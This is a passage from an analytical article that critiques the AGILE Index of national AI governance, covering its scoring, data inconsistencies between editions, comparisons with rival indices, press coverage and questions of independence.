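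The scoring is slightly generous to EU countries. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but by March 2025 only its first provisions applied, such as bans on certain uses of AI. EU countries still got full marks, while South Korea got half. A finer scale would have narrowed the gap. For example, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives 10 points for a fully enforced law, 8 for a partially enforced one, 6 for an adopted one and 4 for a pending one.

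Laws for a particular field of AI are less common than general ones. Eleven countries have them, mostly for self-driving cars or generative AI. The United States, Italy and Norway began with self-driving cars in 2017 and 2018, and China started to regulate generative AI in 2023. Twenty-four countries have data protection laws that cover AI.

All 40 countries take part in some form of international AI governance. France, Japan and South Korea joined every agreement and meeting on the team's list. The United States and Israel are the only two that haven't signed UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, and only Russia stayed out of the UN's Global Digital Compact.

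### Public attitudes and research

People in poorer countries tend to trust AI more and expect more from it. In the 2025 edition, China, Indonesia, Thailand and Mexico are among the most positive, while Sweden, the United States, France, Belgium and Canada are more wary. The first edition found the same pattern, and more than three-quarters of its Chinese respondents said they trusted AI.

The pattern is probably real, but the survey may exaggerate it. Ipsos questioned 23,685 adults online for the 2025 figures. Nearly everyone in a rich country is online, but internet users in a poorer country are more likely to be young, urban and educated. Such people may well be keener on AI than the rest of the population.

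The team found that the gender gap among AI researchers had narrowed, from 4 male authors for every female author in 2017 to 2.2 in 2025. Thailand had the best balance, followed by China, Indonesia and Singapore, while Germany and Japan did badly. These results depend on software that guesses an author's gender from their name.

Research on AI governance, like AI itself, is concentrated in the United States and China. The United States produced 28 percent of the 40 countries' governance papers and China 26 percent. Only 14.7 percent of the papers had authors from more than one of the 40 countries.

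### False trends between the editions

The share of AI papers that deal with governance seems to rise from 3–4 percent in the first edition to about 14 percent in the second, mostly because the team changed its keywords. Measured with the new keywords, the share grew by only four percentage points between 2020 and 2025.

The older figure of 3 or 4 percent is doubtful. In the 2024 edition, Zeng and colleagues report more than 140,000 governance papers and about a million AI papers, which would make the share roughly 14 percent. Either the two totals cover different things or the percentage is wrong.

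The combined share of governance papers from the United States and China also jumped, from 40 percent of the 14-country total in the first edition to 54 percent of the 40-country total in the second. Adding 26 countries should have made their share smaller, so the new method is again the more likely cause.

Other totals are much lower in the second edition, where they cover only one year. The first edition counts two million AI researchers, a million papers and nearly 100,000 patents, and the second counts 420,000 researchers, 200,000 papers and 16,000 patents. The second edition's figure for supercomputing power, 11,500 exaflops, is almost certainly meant to be in petaflops. As printed, it is more than a thousand times the first edition's 9,000 petaflops.

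### Laws passed since March 2025

The 2025 edition uses data up to March 2025, and some of its legal scores quickly went out of date. Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, two months before the edition came out, but the edition describes the law as still being drafted. South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the act was due to take effect in January 2026.

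For either country, having a general AI law in force would add about 0.6 points to the total.

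## How does it compare with other rankings, and how has it been received?

The AGILE Index puts the United States and China at the top, as do other rankings that give heavy weight to how much AI a country has. A ranking that measures how governments protect people from AI puts both much lower.

Three rankings are especially useful for comparison. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes Stanford University's ranking, which measures AI activity. In July 2026, Fudan University in Shanghai published a Global AI Governance Index similar to Zeng's (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）*, 2026). The third, the Global Index on Responsible AI, starts from human rights. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues explain how it works in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (2026).

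| Index | Maker | What it measures | Countries | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE Index 2025 | Zeng and colleagues, Beijing | AI development, governance environment, instruments and "effectiveness" | 40 | 2nd | 1st |
| Global AI Governance Index 2026 | Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Shanghai | AI capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability | 40 | 1st | 2nd |
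| *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, 2023 data | Stanford University, California | AI research, investment, infrastructure and policy activity | 36 | 1st | 2nd |
| Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | Adeleke and colleagues, South Africa | Policies that protect rights, and signs that governments carry them out | 135 | 27th | 42nd |

Other indices cover related subjects. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, assesses how prepared governments are to use AI in public services. In its 2025 edition, countries differed mainly in governance capacity, data and skills, according to CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*. The AI and Democratic Values Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy, compares national policies with democratic and ethical standards. The OECD.AI Index, new in 2026, tracks how far countries have carried out the OECD's recommendation on AI,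 including its provisions on research, skills and international cooperation.

### Why the placings differ

Stanford's tool mostly measures capacity. Its innovation sub-index has 15 indicators, such as papers, patents, AI models and supercomputers, and its economic sub-index has nine. The sub-index for policy, governance and public engagement has only six, and three of those concern social media. A country's AI laws and national strategy account for one indicator each. The United States would do well on it whatever its government did about AI risk.

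Adeleke and colleagues give no points for AI companies, patents or computing power. In each of their five subject areas, 60 percent of the score depends on government policy, 30 percent on wider conditions such as the rule of law, and 10 percent on the involvement of civil society. A binding law earns more than a guideline, and programmes that put a policy into practice earn extra. A country loses between 4 and 10 percent of its total if there are documented cases of its government using AI in unacceptable ways, such as social scoring. Thirty-five countries lost points for this reason.

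The top ten countries in this index are all European, partly because of the EU's AI Act. The Act accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections gained since the first edition, according to a foreword to the main report by Adeleke and colleagues. The AGILE Index also credits countries for the Act, but gives legislation much less weight.

The two indices also rank several countries besides the United States and China very differently. Brazil came 13th of 14 in the 2024 AGILE edition, but it is 11th of 135 in the Global Index on Responsible AI, ahead of Japan, Canada and the United States. Singapore was third in the AGILE Index but is 40th in the Global Index, while Italy was joint ninth in the AGILE Index and is second in the Global Index.

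Thirteen countries appear in both rankings. The correlation between their two orders is only about 0.1, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship (own calculation), so a country's place in one ranking is almost no help in predicting its place in the other. Some of the difference comes from timing, because the newer index uses evidence up to September 2025.

The Fudan index agrees much more closely with Zeng's at the top. It gives the United States 77.5 points, China 71.4 and third-placed France 57.6. The United States scores 95.9 on capability, against a median of about 22. China leads on inclusiveness, with 75.1 to America's 60.4. This dimension covers openly released AI models, the languages they support, and finance for digital infrastructure in poorer countries, all areas in which China is strong. Without inclusiveness, the American lead would grow from 6 points to 13.

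This agreement does not independently confirm the AGILE result, because both teams take data from the TOP500 list of supercomputers, the Data Center Map, Epoch, Stanford's AI Index report, the OECD's incident monitor and Ipsos surveys. Both also count recorded incidents against a country, so they share the bias towards English-language news.

The choice of treaties also matters. The AI and Democratic Values Index has added a measure for the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which Tech Policy Press' *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* calls the first international treaty on the subject. The United States has signed it, but China hasn't. Zeng's team checks nine agreements and meetings, and this treaty is not among them.

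### How Zeng's team rates its rivals

In an appendix to the 2024 edition, Zeng and colleagues compared their index with six other tools: UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit, and the indices from Tortoise Media, Oxford Insights, Stanford and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. They scored each tool from 0 to 3 on the AGILE Index's own dimensions, with 3 meaning "strong alignment with AGILE Index's criteria".

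Other indices can do well on this test only by measuring what the AGILE Index measures. An index of democratic values gets no credit for assessing democratic process, because there is no column for it. The test therefore almost guaranteed the team's conclusion that other indices have a narrow focus and that its own sets "a notable standard" in assessing governance instruments.

Zeng and colleagues describe some of the other indexes fairly. Tortoise Media's does concentrate on AI capacity, and much of the Going Digital Toolkit is about the internet in general. Their description of the Oxford Insights index is less accurate now. They wrote that it didn't consider legislation and ethical norms, but CADE reports that countries with high scores in the 2025 edition tend to have ethical or human-rights frameworks for public-sector AI. The team also attributes the democratic values index to the "European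 council", although an independent organisation based in Washington produces it.

UNESCO's methodology helps a country examine its own readiness, and people in that country do most of the work and write the report. When the AGILE Index's 2024 edition came out, UNESCO was concentrating on small island states, Africa and Latin America, and had published no ranking. Zeng and colleagues call the two projects complementary because UNESCO supplies a theoretical basis and the AGILE Index covers the leading AI countries, which UNESCO had not yet assessed.

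That seems right, but the AGILE Index also criticises UNESCO for emphasising whether laws and strategies exist, even though the index's own instruments pillar mostly records the same thing.

The 2025 edition has no such scoring. Instead, Zeng and colleagues briefly describe recent changes to five publications, not including UNESCO's methodology. They don't mention the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose first edition came out in 2024. Adeleke and colleagues likewise leave the AGILE Index out of their survey of the field. These omissions are odd, because both teams match their indicators to the same UNESCO recommendation.

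### Testing the scores

Adeleke and colleagues have done much more than Zeng's team to show how robust their ranking is. Their statistical "pre-audit", done with a tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recalculated the ranking in 47 ways, with different weights, scales and methods of averaging. The published range for each country comes from a smaller set of 13 similar methods, which makes the ranking look more stable than the full set would. The United States could have come anywhere from 21st to 33rd.

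Even among the similar methods, only about a third of countries moved by five places or fewer. If an index checked this thoroughly has such wide ranges, readers should be wary of small differences in one that has published none.

Adeleke and colleagues call the pre-audit independent, which somewhat overstates the case. The main report thanks Daniela Benavente for her statistical review of the index, and she also co-wrote the methodology. Still, anyone who doubts the result can repeat the work, because the team has published its survey data and the script that calculates the scores. The Fudan center describes no comparable test of its own ranking.

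Adeleke and colleagues are also more careful about what they claim to measure. They say their index doesn't directly assess whether policies achieve their aims or how AI affects people's rights. The AGILE Index doesn't measure either of these, but one of its pillars is called Governance Effectiveness.

They do at least look for signs that governments have acted on their policies. They found such evidence in only 55 percent of the cases where a policy was active, and in 45 percent in the Global South. The AGILE Index's yes-or-no scoring usually doesn't distinguish between having a policy and acting on it.

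### Press coverage and the World Economic Forum

China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, put China's strength in the headline of its article on the first edition, but the text reported that the United States came first. It also reported that China ranked ninth in data centers, with only 2.5 percent of the 14 countries' total. Asia News Network republished the text.

In one place, the article is more favorable to China than its source is. It attributes China's high score relative to its income to "superior quality AI development and effective AI governance". In the 2024 edition, Zeng and colleagues wrote about the level of China's AI development, not its quality.

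China Daily covered the Fudan index in a similar way two years later. Its *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) states the American lead in the headline, then describes China as the only major developing country among the top-ranked economies.

The most prominent international coverage of the AGILE Index is *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI*, an article the World Economic Forum published in October 2025 that represents its author's views, not the Forum's. The author welcomes the index as a way to find gaps in governance and says its real value isn't in ranking countries. This is a sensible reading, but several of the article's claims don't match the index.

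The most obvious problem concerns regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. According to the article, Singapore, the United Kingdom and South Korea are top performers in the index because they have adopted "agile mechanisms" such as sandboxes and ethics-by-design frameworks. The 2024 edition counted sandboxes for financial AI, but the 2025 edition, which the article is about, doesn't.

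In the appendix to the 2025 edition, Zeng and colleagues say that the dimension on impact assessment has two indicators, but they list only one, on whether a government has introduced impact assessments. The index's total of 43 indicators is correct only if that dimension has one indicator. Sandboxes therefore can't have raised any country's score in 2025, unless a team member counted a sandbox as something else.

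The article also claims that richer countries lead middle-income ones by over 40 points in their ability to put regulation into practice. The index doesn't measure that ability. The closest measure is the instruments pillar, where the gap was 20 points. The gap may be larger on one of the pillar's seven dimensions, but none of them measures a government's ability to implement regulation.

A third claim is that countries with publicly available governance data score "markedly higher". Zeng and colleagues list no such finding, but it would be hard to avoid. Team members score most instruments by reading public documents, so a government that publishes nothing can hardly earn points.

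The author doesn't mention that China came first, and ends by promoting the Global Regulatory Innovation Platform, a Forum project. They compare the index to a dashboard and the platform to a steering wheel. The article shows that the index has reached an international audience, but it doesn't evaluate the index and isn't a suitable source for the index's findings.

### Use by institutions and scholars

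There is little evidence that other bodies use the index to make decisions. The clearest institutional interest is in the team's separate safety index, which Saudi officials cited because their country had ranked well. Luxembourg's bankers' association, ABBL, also has a summary of the safety index on its website. This is weak evidence of use, because the summary ends with an offer to "condense this into a short web teaser" and was apparently pasted from a chatbot without being checked.

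The AGILE Index has not become a common standard in China either. In November 2025, four months after the second edition, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance complained in *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* that the world lacked a common "yardstick" for turning broad agreement on AI governance into measurable standards.

The only known substantial scholarly assessment of the AGILE Index is in the Fudan report. In it, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance treats the AGILE Index and Stanford's tool as the two most representative indices in the field. The center describes the AGILE Index as more like a diagnostic tool for the maturity of a country's governance, and singles out its tracking of AI incidents.

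The Fudan team criticizes existing indices for looking mainly at diversity and compliance within each country. These indices don't measure whether a country helps others, for example by financing digital infrastructure in the Global South, or whether people in poorer countries can afford to use AI. This is a fair description of the AGILE Index, which measures international participation by signatures and attendance. But the Fudan team was introducing a competing index built around these subjects, so it had an incentive to find them missing from other indices.

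The criticism is about scope, not the weights, the incident data or the accuracy of individual countries' scores. There appears to be little published scrutiny of the index, though there may be other reviews, particularly in Chinese journals.

### Is the index independent?

No known publication accuses Zeng's team of favouring China. The case for suspecting such bias is inferred from the team's position and some of its choices.

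The index's position is awkward because Chinese public bodies pay for it, its chief scientist sits on national committees that help govern AI, and China came first in 2025.

There are signs of partiality in the text too. In the 2024 edition's table of national AI laws, Zeng and colleagues write that China's rules on generative AI and its data protection law show the country's "unwavering commitment to ethical AI practices". The entries for the other four countries contain nothing like this. The rules in question cover only generative AI, although the team's own standard called for a law on all aspects of AI. (The team was just as generous to several other countries.)

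Other evidence suggests the team wasn't simply trying to flatter China. In 2024 it ranked the United States first and gave China a low score for governance environment. In 2025 it again placed China towards the lower end for general quality of government. Its list of international efforts also includes a network of AI safety institutes that the United States led and China didn't belong to.

The team has also published its method in some detail, and many of its figures come from the OECD, the World Bank, Stanford and Ipsos. The team can't adjust those figures to suit China, though it chooses which ones to use.

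Government funding doesn't settle the matter either, because it is common in this field. Canadian and British public bodies helped fund the Adeleke and colleagues report, which ranks Britain seventh and Canada 25th. The nationality of an index's makers is also a poor guide. The Fudan report opens with a quotation from Xi Jinping and ends by praising a Chinese approach to AI governance, yet it ranks the United States first.

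The outside data do least to limit the team's judgment in the instruments pillar, which makes up a quarter of the total score. Twelve of its 13 indicators depend on team members' reading of documents. Four of its dimensions, including impact assessment and standards, have only one yes-or-no indicator each. One generous "yes" on any of these adds 3.6 points to a country's total, nearly as much as the American lead over China in 2024.

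Adeleke and colleagues also have to rely on judgement, so they have researchers in a worldwide network submit evidence for each decision. Reviewers who didn't collect the evidence check the coding, and a central team then looks for inconsistencies between countries. Zeng and colleagues describe no outside review of their coding in the 2025 edition. With 40 countries and 12 indicators, a few researchers with no stake in the result could check all 480 judgements.
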